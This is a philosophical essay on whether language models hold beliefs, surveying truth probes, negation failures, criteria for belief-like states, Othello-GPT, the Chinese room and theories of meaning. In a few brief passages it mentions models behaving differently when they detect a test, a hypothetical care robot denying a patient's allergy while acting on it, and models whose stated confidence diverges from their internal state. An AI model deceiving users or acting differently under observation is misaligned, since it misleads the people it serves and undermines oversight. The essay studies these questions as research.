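Even when a model answers coherently about unfamiliar cases, a representationalist will still ask what state inside it produced the answers. One model might have a state that tracks whether a sentence is true, and another a state that tracks whether people would say it. Both would accept "amoxicillin is a penicillin", which is true and is what people who write about the drug say. Their answers would differ only where common opinion is wrong or doubtful. "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch" is doubtful but often repeated, and it was on a list of scientific facts that researchers used to look for a state that tracks truth inside a model.

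*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) gives a practical reason for looking inside a language model. An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting them choose which event would win them a dollar. A language model can't spend a dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about one. But researchers can read every number in an openly available model, change any of them, and restart the model from the same state as often as they like, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for something inside the model that distinguishes true sentences from false ones and that the model uses to work out what to write.

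### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe. Researchers start with hundreds or thousands of plain statements that they can confidently label true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "Rome is the name of a country". They feed each statement to the model and record its activity at one layer, one of the successive stages of calculation between the text and the prediction of the next word. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every word or punctuation mark. Researchers usually copy the list for the last word or mark, because information in these models flows only forwards, so only the last position can reflect the whole statement. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, that list has 4,096 numbers. The probe is trained on the numbers and labels, without seeing the words.

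Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard kind of probe:

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

h is the list of numbers for one statement, μ is the average of these lists over the training statements, and w is a list of weights, one for each number. The probe multiplies each entry of h − μ by its weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the total into p, a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones.

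Suppose each list had only two numbers and training had produced the weights (1, 0.5). A statement with h − μ = (2, −1) would give a total of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and p would be about 0.82. A statement with (−1, −2) would give −2, and p would be about 0.12. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, and p rises as the activity moves that way. Researchers call it a truth direction, although the training guarantees only that it separates the statements on their list.

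### The trouble with "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on about 6,000 statements on six subjects, including animals, companies and chemical elements. The probes did well even on a subject left out of their training. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30B in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), and the rebuilt probes classified 81 to 83 per cent of statements about science correctly. When they added "not" to some of the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. New probes trained on the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies reached only 53 to 60 per cent.

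Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It gives the probe pairs consisting of a statement and its denial, and trains it to keep this quantity small:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probe's outputs for the statement (p⁺) and the denial (p⁻) add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from giving 0.5 every time. The rebuilt probes met this target almost perfectly but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. At the model's last layer, they gave an average of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to sentences with one, so they had mostly learned to detect the word "not".

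Better data can fix that particular mistake, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a more basic problem would remain. A probe that detected "most people believe this" would also tend to give opposite answers to a statement and its denial. Labels don't rule out such a probe either, because researchers can label only settled questions, and on those the truth is usually also what textbooks state and most people believe.

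Later researchers largely solved the problem with negation in simple factual statements. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues found two directions in a model's activity, one that separates true from false whatever the wording and one that reverses when the sentence contains "not". Poulis and colleagues then trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using only sentences without "not". From the fourth layer to the tenth, the probes classified nearly all such sentences correctly and nearly all negated ones incorrectly. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way classified both kinds correctly. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early layers mainly represent the form of the sentence, and that the model computes its truth later.

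*Social Priors* (2026) describes a probe that researchers trained once on Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and translations along with their negations, and then applied unchanged to 15 versions of the model. Given two new statements, one true and one false, the probe typically ranked the true one higher 96 per cent of the time. It is still not a dependable lie detector, because when set strictly enough to pass only 1 per cent of false statements, it typically passed just half of the true ones.

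Probes also do less well when a model has to calculate. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions were reliable mainly for recalled facts and became unreliable when the model had to calculate and keep track of intermediate results, as in counting how many of five cities are in Germany. A probe trained on facts about drugs might therefore classify "amoxicillin is a penicillin" correctly but misclassify a statement about the total amount of a drug Ana has taken this week.

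*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with classifiers given only the wording of the statements. Probes trained on comparisons between numbers correctly classified 97 per cent of Spanish translations, against 49 per cent for the wording-only classifiers, so the probes were detecting something in the model that had little to do with wording. But when the training statements all said "larger than" and the test statements "smaller than", the probe was right only 7 per cent of the time for a model with 13 billion weights and 55 per cent of the time for one with 70 billion.

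The possibility that truth probes detect common opinion has been harder to rule out. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe for what people of a past era believed points in a direction almost unrelated to the truth probe's. This counts against the idea that truth probes detect whatever somebody has believed. But they could still be detecting present-day opinion, which agrees with the truth on nearly every statement researchers can use. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that its probes probably capture the overlap between widely held beliefs and facts.

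Whether the robot's model tracks truth or expert consensus matters more for some of Ana's questions than for others. Its advice about amoxicillin would be the same either way, because the two agree. But there is no consensus about what is in Ana's drawer, so a model that tracked only what people generally say would have no basis for an answer.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

After these failures, Herrmann and Levinstein set out four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

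The first is accuracy. On questions where the model ought to know the answer, what researchers read from its state should mostly be true, though individual beliefs can be wrong. People attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, and mostly false beliefs would not explain it.

Coherence requires the readings to be consistent with one another. If the state marks "Ana is allergic to penicillin" as true, it should mark the denial as false. It should also give the same reading to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". This consistency should extend to compound sentences.

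Uniformity means that one method of reading the state works across subjects, from cities to drugs. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for the researchers' benefit. A model that kept track of truth in a different way for each subject would in some sense have beliefs, but nobody could use a method that read its beliefs about cities to find out what it believed about drugs.

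Finally, the model must use the state to produce what it writes. Suppose an engineer finds a pattern in the model of Ana's robot that correctly separates true from false statements, gives opposite readings for a sentence and its denial, and works as well for geography as for medicine. She then alters the pattern so that the probe reads "Ana is allergic to penicillin" as false, but nothing else about the robot changes. Because it still warns Ana about the tablet and leaves amoxicillin out of her travel bag, the pattern fails this fourth condition even though it meets the first three.

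Levinstein and Herrmann explain how this could happen by describing a man whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The man makes excellent forecasts by reversing his uncle's predictions. These forecasts are based entirely on the uncle's opinions, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to his own predictions. Similarly, a probe can extract an accurate answer from information that the model uses in some other way or not at all. The number the probe outputs need not be the model's degree of belief either, since training adjusts the probe to correct the probe's mistakes and does not change the model.

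To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers change the state and watch the output. The expected result is easy to predict for grammar. If they change a model's internal record of the word "people" from plural to singular, "is" should become a more likely next word than "are". The expected result is less clear for belief, because a believer's actions also depend on its aims. An honest adviser and a swindler both do better with true beliefs, but they use them differently. Researchers have therefore mostly used simple tasks. They ask a model whether "Paris is in France" is true, push its activity towards the false end of the truth direction, and check whether it becomes less likely to answer "true".

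In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four conditions. They trained linear probes on the main stream of activity through a model's layers and on single attention heads, the small components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy, and shifting the activity along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results for single heads were particularly encouraging, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that these results fit some standard accounts of belief, such as a minimal functionalism, on which a state counts as a belief because of its role in the system.

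This is the most direct support so far for the representationalist's case, but coherence is a serious weak point. If a model's internal mark changes with the phrasing, it may be marking the phrasing. The result on use is also limited, because changing the output by pushing along a direction shows only that the rest of the model responds to that direction. To show that the model normally depends on it, researchers would also have to remove the pattern and see what the model can no longer do.

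*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) went beyond true-or-false questions and examined when models take back a wrong answer they have just given. They seldom did, even when they had the knowledge to see the mistake. Probes showed that the models' internal states tended to mark the answers they kept as correct and the answers they withdrew as incorrect, whatever the truth was. Steering those states changed whether the models withdrew their answers. The states therefore affected what the models did next even when the states were wrong, as false beliefs would.

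### Representing the world and acting on it

Truth is only one of the things a model might represent. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models meet the main requirements of five kinds of theory about what makes an inner state stand for something in the world.

Informational theories require the state to carry information about the thing it represents, as smoke does about fire. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Using probes, researchers could determine from the model's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

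That alone doesn't show that the model represents the board. The model might store only the list of moves, and the probe might work out the position using rules it learned during its own training. The philosopher Jerry Fodor required a representation to have effects. The researchers tested for these by editing the activity that stood for a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

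Fodor also required representations to interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence includes a small model that learned clock arithmetic, in which four hours after ten is two. It first memorised its examples, then developed a general method that amounts to placing the numbers around a circle. Structural theories compare a representation to a map, whose parts are related in the same way as the places they stand for. Given numerical codes for shades of red, the text-only model GPT-3 could predict the codes for shades of blue, which suggests its inner states for colours are related much as the colours are.

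According to the last group of theories, what a state represents depends on its history. For example, a state in a toad's visual system represents small, dark, moving things because toads that had it caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training plays the same role as natural selection by keeping the weights that reduce errors in prediction. Unlike mutations, adjustments to weights aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters.

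They also report contrary evidence. Some of Othello-GPT's skill seems to come from many narrow rules, and models that have learned that A is B have often failed to answer that B is A. Even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the five requirements to a slight degree. Still, the editing experiments make it hard to argue that these models contain only associations between words.

Representations are not enough for belief, because nearly every theory also requires a believer to be disposed to act on them. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for such dispositions in language models inconclusive. Programs that use language models to write software break a task into parts, test their work and change their plans when something fails, which is naturally described in terms of beliefs and goals. But users set those goals, many such programs keep no memory between sessions, and a small change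 of wording can alter what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability the most serious threat. They suggest that each session may have its own believer, as on the virtual instance view, or that a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, may underlie the changes. They think the question will be easier to settle for representationalists, who can use complete access to a model's interior, than for interpretationists, who have to rely on behaviour.

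Ana's robot avoids one of these difficulties because its file keeps a record of her allergy from one day to the next, but it doesn't avoid the instability. If the robot packed amoxicillin when she asked for her "tablets" and left it out when she asked for her "medicines", an accurate inner state about the allergy would not be guiding its actions as a belief should.

### The case for starting with behaviour

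Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that probes of a model's internal states are too fragile and too coarse to identify its beliefs unless researchers first study what the model does in many different situations.

One objection to probing is that a probe can find only what researchers train it to look for. In Othello-GPT, probes for "black" and "white" gave very different results from probes for "mine" and "yours". Similarly, a probe meant to detect truth might instead detect whether a statement is reasonable or matches expert opinion.

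Friedman and Duede's main argument concerns acceptance, a state that the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A doctor may doubt that Ana's childhood rash was a penicillin allergy but still accept that Ana is allergic when writing a prescription. Like a belief, the doctor's acceptance guides what she does, fits with her other plans and could concern any subject. The difference appears when the circumstances change. If Ana had a dangerous infection that only penicillin could treat, the doctor might stop treating the allergy as settled without learning anything new about it. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes could detect this difference. They raise the same doubt about fragmented belief, in which a person believes one thing in some situations and something else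 in others.

They borrow two examples from neuroscientists who made a similar complaint about research on the brain. Nobody who studied an ostrich feather by itself would discover that birds fly. And researchers who studied weakly electric fish first used signals that covered the whole fish. When they later watched the fish hunt, they realised that these signals come mainly from other fish, while prey produces signals that cover only a small part of the body. They then tested the fish with these narrower signals and found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

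The argument is convincing against anyone who would rely on a probe alone. It is weaker against the four conditions, since testing for use already means observing behaviour, but it does show that one kind of task is not enough. Asking a model whether Paris is in France while pushing its activity one way or the other can't separate belief from acceptance. An experimenter could instead raise and lower the stakes in a medical case and record both the advice and the probe's reading. If the advice changed with the stakes while the reading stayed the same, the probe would have helped to distinguish belief from acceptance, which Friedman and Duede think it fails to do.

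Behavioural tests have limits too. Block's table of conversations would pass any behavioural test it was long enough to cover. Friedman and Duede also acknowledge that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, in which case more tests of the same kind might not help.

### When the probe and the behaviour disagree

Suppose Ana's robot tells her daughter that Ana has no allergies, while a probe classifies "Ana is allergic to penicillin" as true. An engineer should first suspect the probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an easily overlooked flaw in probes. A probe trained only on cases where the model does as it is told can't distinguish the truth from the answer the model is supposed to give. It may then fail in other cases, even though the truth can still be read from the model's activity. The strict probe that Slocum and colleagues used on implanted facts calls for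 similar caution.

If the probe is sound, the engineer can alter the state the probe reads and see whether the robot's behavior changes. If it doesn't, the robot contains the information without using it, like the uncle whose forecasts are useful only to his nephew. But suppose the robot leaves penicillin out of Ana's bag and starts packing it once the engineer alters the state. The robot was then using the information about Ana's allergy while denying the allergy to the daughter. Williams's machine could not be insincere in this way. The robot's false statement would be more than a malfunction if, for example, someone had instructed it to keep Ana's medical history private.

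A model's stated confidence can fail to match both its internal state and its choices. *Not One Belief* (2026) used a probe to follow the internal state of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, through conversations in which a user replied to its answer. The probe's reading tracked which answer the model kept, but the model's stated confidence did not. An observer who relied only on what the model said about itself would miss this disagreement between two parts of its behaviour.

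The views can also disagree in the opposite case. A robot might protect Ana from penicillin in every situation anyone tried, although no probe could find a state that marked her allergy as true. An interpretationist would say that the robot believes she is allergic, and so would a dispositionalist who looked only at behaviour. A representationalist could keep searching for a more scattered state, since a failed search with one kind of probe proves little. But if a complete account of the robot's workings showed that no such state existed, the representationalist would have to deny that the robot had the belief, regardless of its behaviour.

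## Whether the machine's states mean anything to it

Suppose Ana's robot has an inner state that tracks her allergy, is consistent with the robot's other states and guides what it does, which is everything a representationalist could require of a belief. Some philosophers would still deny that this state is a belief. A line on a hospital chart is about Ana only because people wrote it and can read it, and these philosophers think the same is true of anything inside a computer. They call being about something "intentionality", a term that has no special connection with intending. The chart has derived intentionality, because its meaning comes from the people who use it. A nurse's thought about Ana is supposed to have original intentionality, which does not come from anyone else.

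### The Chinese room

Searle (1980) gave the best-known argument of this kind in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He directed it at a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a reader will say no, although the story leaves this out. Schank's program could give the same answer because it held information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story.

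Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to pass out in response to the ones that come in, and he identifies every symbol by its shape alone. The people outside call the incoming symbols stories and questions, and call the outgoing ones answers, but he doesn't know this. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He is now doing what the computer does, and he doesn't understand a word of the stories. The argument is roughly this:

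1. A person can carry out any program by following rules about the shapes of symbols, without understanding what the symbols mean.
2. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant to understanding that this person lacks.
3. So running a program is never enough for understanding.

Searle applied the conclusion to belief as well. He argued that the belief that it is raining is defined by its content, which people can express in different symbols, whereas a program deals only with the symbols. He also held that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's program. A language model's calculations are mostly multiplications and additions, so a person could do them on paper, given many lifetimes. She could produce the Chinese for "amoxicillin is a penicillin" without knowing that it was about a drug.

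Searle's argument allows that machines can think, and he held that only a machine could, because he counted brains as machines of a special kind. In his view, a brain has the causal powers, or physical capacities, to produce understanding and belief. He left open whether other materials might have these powers too, and compared the question to asking whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

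The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the person is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of person, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person does not. A defender of the systems reply can deny that, since the man is carrying out a process whose subject matter he can't access, somewhat like Stich's speaker, whose brain applies a grammatical rule that she does not believe. Searle's better point is that his opponents' only evidence that the system understands is its good answers, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. The example therefore shows that someone can run the program without understanding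 Chinese, but it doesn't settle whether anything in the room understands it.

Another objection, the robot reply, is that although a computer shut in a box might understand nothing, one that controlled a robot with a camera, arms and legs could. Searle pointed out that this gives up the claim that thinking is only handling symbols, since it adds causal connections with the world. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he passes out move the arms, but he doesn't know this. In Ana's flat, one symbol might arrive whenever the camera picks up an amoxicillin tablet, and by following his rules he might answer with a symbol that makes the arm take the tablet away. He would learn nothing about tablets from this, and he concluded that the robot would have no beliefs about them.

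This answer again depends on the man's ignorance. According to the robot reply, the symbol is about amoxicillin because amoxicillin normally causes it and it normally leads to actions that suit amoxicillin. These connections exist whether or not the man knows about them, just as a nerve cell can carry a signal from the eye without knowing what an eye is. If meaning consists in such connections, the symbol has a meaning. Searle thinks meaning requires more, but his example cannot establish this because it only adds a man who is unaware of the connections.

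However, connections with the world are very common. Searle's own example is an automatic door, which people say "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell. Anyone who credits a robot, but not the door, with beliefs has to say what else the robot needs.

### Learning what a sign indicates

To find what machines lack, Dretske (1985), in *Machines and the mental*, looked at how a sign comes to affect behaviour. His main example, as Beckermann reports in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, is a police dog trained to wag its tail when it smells marijuana in luggage. Some state of the dog's brain occurs when marijuana is nearby, so in one sense the state means that marijuana is there, as smoke means fire. This state makes the tail wag, but according to Dretske, what it means plays no part in the explanation. When a person smells marijuana and wags a finger to signal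 it, the finger moves because the person's state means that marijuana is there.

Dretske argues that believers act because of what their inner states mean, whereas machines act only because those states occur, so a machine's states are not beliefs even when they carry the right information. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he added that symbols are information in the true sense only if they are at least somewhat relevant to whoever or whatever is handling them.

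Dretske uses learning to explain how meaning can affect behavior. A person who has often heard a doorbell and then found a visitor comes to treat the sound as a sign of visitors. The sound gets its meaning from the link between bells and visitors, and repeated exposure to that link has changed how her brain handles the sound. The meaning therefore helps to explain why she now goes to the door when she hears the bell.

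In Dretske's fuller theory, learning also determines what a state means, because the state's content is whatever it acquired the job of indicating. The state can fail at that job. If a child is playing with the bell, the state that is supposed to indicate visitors occurs when no visitor is there, and it misrepresents the situation. Dretske regarded the possibility of error as essential to meaning, and Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* quotes him as saying that only a system that can get things wrong has "something approximating meaning" when it gets them right.

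The theory distinguishes two versions of Ana's robot. The first receives the sentence "Ana is allergic to penicillin" from the hospital. The sentence stops the robot from fetching penicillin because a programmer who understood the sentence set the robot up that way. Ana's reactions have never influenced how the robot treats the sentence. If the clerk confused her with another patient, the sentence is false, but only by the standards of the people who can read it.

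The second robot has no record. It watches patients through its camera after each dose, and a trainer corrects it whenever it fails to call a nurse to someone who is having an allergic reaction. Because one of its inner states, R, tends to occur during these reactions, training strengthens the link between R and calling the nurse. R then causes the robot to call because of what R indicated during training. One afternoon Ana falls asleep in the sun, her skin turns red, R occurs, and the robot calls the nurse. The robot has made a mistake by a standard that came from its own training, whether or not anyone reads R.

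Or perhaps the robot has made no mistake, because R's job was only to indicate red skin. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use a frog to describe the standard form of this problem. Flies usually cause a certain state in the frog's brain, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee" and can never be wrong. Theorists usually answer that the state means what evolution or learning selected it to detect. But if every red patient in the robot's training was having an allergic reaction, R could equally well have been selected to detect red skin or allergic reactions. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that Dretske's appeal to learning does not make misrepresentation possible. The robot's trainers could reduce the difficulty by including sunburned patients and correcting the robot when it called a nurse to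 them, but they could never include everything that looks like an allergic reaction.

Beckermann raises a different objection, using the example of a dog called Hasso who has learned that a bell means there is a full bowl in the kitchen. Dretske's own account of the doorbell implies that the bell's meaning helps explain what Hasso does, so the theory can't distinguish people from dogs. Beckermann also doubts that a sign's meaning makes anyone act. If Hasso's owner decides to ring the bell when it rains instead, the bell's meaning changes from that day on. But Hasso will still run to the kitchen, because he acts on what he takes the bell to mean, and he may be astonished to find no food.

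Dretske has an answer to the second point. Hasso's inner state got its meaning from the link between bell and food that held during his training, so on the first rainy day that state misrepresents the kitchen. Dretske's theory was meant to allow this kind of error.

Beckermann thinks Hasso has beliefs because Hasso responds to the bell in such varied ways. If the kitchen door is shut, he may jump out of a window and come back in through the garden. If he can't get there at all, he may whimper in front of his owner, and if he isn't hungry, he stays on the sofa. A belief that there is food in the kitchen explains all these responses, while no single trained movement does. Beckermann sees no obstacle in principle to a machine having beliefs too. It would need senses that put it into a certain state when, and normally only when, something is the case, and it would need to be able to learn to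 enter the same state when it meets a sign for that thing. The second robot could qualify if it learned to connect the word "reaction" on a chart with R.

The first robot then seems more like a nurse who believes in the allergy because she read about it, and who may never have seen Ana react to anything. Diller points out in *Designing Androids* that people get most of what they know from what others say and write, since nobody could observe it all personally. People would have very few beliefs if each one had to come from their own experience of the fact. Dretske's requirement is more plausible for the individual words in a sentence than for the whole sentence. A reader who has learned what "allergic" and "penicillin" stand for can then accept a new sentence about Ana on trust, but a program that only matches strings of letters hasn't learned what either word stands for.

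A language model has learned something about both words, but perhaps only how they occur in text. Millière and Buckner report an argument that learning to predict the next word does not give a model's states the function of tracking anything outside language, but that later training can. In that later training, people rate the model's answers partly for factual accuracy, which favours states that help the model match the world. If this is right, a model could have states about penicillin without having a body. However, raters can reward only what seems accurate to them, so the training may select states that track informed opinion instead. The same uncertainty affects truth probes.

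### Doubts about original meaning

Searle and Dretske both assume that people's thoughts have meaning that nobody gave them. Dennett (1988) rejects this in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, and his main example is a drinks machine. Its coin detector enters a state, Q, when it accepts an American quarter. If a metal slug also causes Q, that counts as a mistake only because the machine's owners want quarters. Suppose the machine is shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, size and metal as American quarters, and its new owner chose it because its detector accepts balboas. Q now means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, and an American quarter counts as a slug, although nothing inside the detector has changed.

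Most philosophers would accept this for a drinks machine, but Dennett says the same about people. On his view, what a person's state means depends on what the state is for, and no deeper fact settles its meaning when its purpose is unclear. He asks readers to imagine building a giant robot to protect their bodies while they sleep until the year 2401. The robot must make its own plans, because it has to find energy and escape dangers its builder can't foresee, yet it has purposes only because its builder wanted to survive. Dennett argues that human purposes came about in a similar way, through natural selection, so if getting its purposes from something else meant the robot couldn't have beliefs, people couldn't have them either.

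A defender of original meaning can object that natural selection has no purposes from which people's states could derive their meaning, so that meaning must be original. But then a process without purposes has produced creatures whose states have meaning, and the defender must explain why evolution could do this and the training of a robot could not. Searle answers that evolution produced brains with the right causal powers, but he does not say what those powers are.

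### A library that answers questions

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, technologies that pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism. On this view, a language model's sentences get their meaning from the people who wrote its training text, just as a printed sentence gets its meaning from its author. A printing press can transmit an author's meaning without believing anything, so a model's meaningful output is no reason to think the model believes anything.

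Language models write sentences that no author ever wrote, which is a difficulty for the library view. Lederman and Mahowald show how the view can deal with it. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the accidental copy still refers to Shakespeare, because a chain of causes leads back to someone who meant to refer to him. A program that copies single words at random from books also produces words with meanings. But if it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, because it is a fluke, like a sentence drawn in sand by the wind. Another program takes a sentence that somebody wrote and replaces the name in it. Its output, "Barack Obama was born in 1564", is new and false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

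Lederman and Mahowald propose that a language model preserves intelligibility. It produces intelligible text because its training text was intelligible, and it would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. Preserving grammar generally isn't enough to make a sentence meaningful, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical nonsense. Because the model preserves intelligibility, its new sentences inherit the meanings of their words and whatever makes those words into a meaningful whole. The robot's sentence "Ana should avoid amoxicillin" can therefore mean what it seems to mean, even if no author wrote it and the robot has no beliefs.

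Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who helped lead the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so the name can't have inherited this reference from the training text. In a stricter test, a model would draw a new picture out of typed characters, then name and describe its parts, which would not have existed before. Models that write software do something similar whenever they name a new function and use that name later in the program.

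A defender of the library view has to find a person who gave the name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The people who rated the model's answers in training.** But they expect that models without this training could also invent names.
- **The model's builders.** A thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But if one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model to measure the probability of sentences, it would be odd if only the first model's names referred to anything.
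- **The user who asked for the name.** But a program that generated random requests might produce the same request by chance, and "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader.** They find this the most promising, but a reader can understand a sentence in the sand just as well, and the wind did not mean anything by it.

A simpler explanation is that the model intended "Marion Starlight" as a name for Robespierre. This explanation also predicts how the model would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. For an interpretationist, its success is evidence that language models have beliefs and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become somewhat more confident that language models have beliefs.

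A defender of the library view could resist even this modest conclusion. The training text contains many cases of people introducing a name and then using it consistently, so the defender could say that the model passes on the practice of naming along with the words. This explains why the model uses the name consistently, but it is less clear that it explains why the name refers to Robespierre, since in the human practice somebody has to choose whom the name is for. Millière and Buckner describe another option, from the philosopher Jessica Pepp, in which inventing a name may take only a basic ability to have a particular thing in mind, without full beliefs or intentions.

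### Davidson's requirement

Davidson was an interpretationist, but he set a much higher standard for belief than Dennett did. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he argued that creatures without language have no beliefs, because having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, and having that concept requires language.

Davidson supported the first step with an example about surprise. A man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and is surprised to find no coin. Davidson took the surprise to involve noticing a difference between what the man believed and how things are, which means having a belief about a belief. For the second step, he suggested that communicating with others about a shared world gives a creature the idea of a truth that can differ from what it believes.

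Davidson also thought that without language there is too little to determine what a creature believes. A dog chases a cat, loses sight of it and barks up an oak, which is also the oldest tree around and the one the cat climbed last time. Nothing the dog does shows which of these descriptions matches how it thinks of the tree. Language matters here because, as Beckermann explains, Davidson held that finding out what a speaker's sentences mean and what she believes is a single process.

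Infants are the most awkward case for this view. A one-year-old who has seen someone put a biscuit in a tin will go to the tin for it. But children usually can't say that someone else has a false belief until about age four. If they lack the concept of belief until then, Davidson's requirement implies that the one-year-old does not believe the biscuit is in the tin. Surprise may not require the concept either. To be surprised by an empty bowl, Hasso has to notice that it is not as he expected, but he need not think about his expectation and judge it false.

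Beckermann suggests working out a state's content from what causes it as well as from what it makes the animal do. Hasso's state normally occurs when there is food in his bowl, so its content is roughly that there is food there. This method won't tell us whether the other dog thinks of the tree as an oak or as the oldest tree. But a belief with vague content is still a belief, and even Searle found it natural to credit dogs and monkeys with mental states.

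Language models can discuss false beliefs fluently, and Millière and Buckner cite studies in which the best of them match people on tests of reasoning about other minds. If we judge Ana's robot by its conversation, it would therefore meet Davidson's standard more easily than her dog would, which is an odd result. Someone who doubts that the robot's words mean anything to it will not accept this, because they can doubt that it understands the word "belief" just as they doubt that it understands "penicillin".

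### Consciousness

Some philosophers think that a state can mean something to a machine only if the machine is conscious. Searle, the best-known defender of this view, held that a state has content of its own only if its owner could, at least in principle, become conscious of it. A sleeping nurse's belief that Ana has an allergy meets this condition, because the nurse can bring it to mind when she wakes up. If computers are not conscious, none of their states can meet it, so they have no beliefs.

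In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle supported the requirement by observing that people always think of a thing in some particular way. A man can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, even though they are the same thing. Searle argued that facts about the man's brain cells or behaviour can't by themselves distinguish the two desires, and that only a connection with conscious thought can.

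Critics reply that behaviour can distinguish thinking of something as water from thinking of it as H₂O. A man who has never heard of H₂O will reach for a bottle labelled "water" but not one labelled "H₂O", and he will answer questions about the two differently. Interpretationists go further and, as Lederman and Mahowald note, do not make belief depend on conscious experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that someone who rejects Searle's link between understanding and consciousness could hold that a program creates the first without the second. A robot might also have the consciousness, desires and beliefs of a dog but understand no language.

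The claim that computers are not conscious is also open to question. Millière and Buckner report that philosophers and scientists increasingly agree that current language models are probably not conscious. Leading theories of consciousness require features that these models lack, such as feedback loops and a "global workspace" where different parts of a system share information. But in one survey, 67 per cent of American adults credited ChatGPT with some degree of consciousness. Schwitzgebel's belief* doesn't depend on whether a machine is conscious, but someone who accepts Searle's requirement must decide that a machine is conscious before crediting it with beliefs.

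### What a body, sensors and learning change

Suppose the manufacturer gives Ana's robot better cameras and a hand with a sense of touch, and lets it learn for a year from the patients it looks after.

Dretske holds that a state has meaning only because of what its owner has learned. Cameras that feed a fixed program would add nothing, since a smoke alarm has a sensor too. But his theory has trouble with software, because software can be copied. After the year is over, the manufacturer could copy the trained program into a thousand new robots that have never met a patient. On his theory, R would mean something in the first robot and nothing in the others, although they all work in exactly the same way. It seems more natural to say that the copies inherit R's job along with the program, but then a machine can have meaningful states without having learned anything itself.

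Sensors make the library view harder to defend. Ana might find an unlabeled white tablet, and the robot might call it "the Tuesday tablet" and warn her about it again the following week. The robot's camera and its own file link this name to the tablet, with no author involved. The general words in the warning could still have got their meaning from other people's writing, as most of Ana's own words did.

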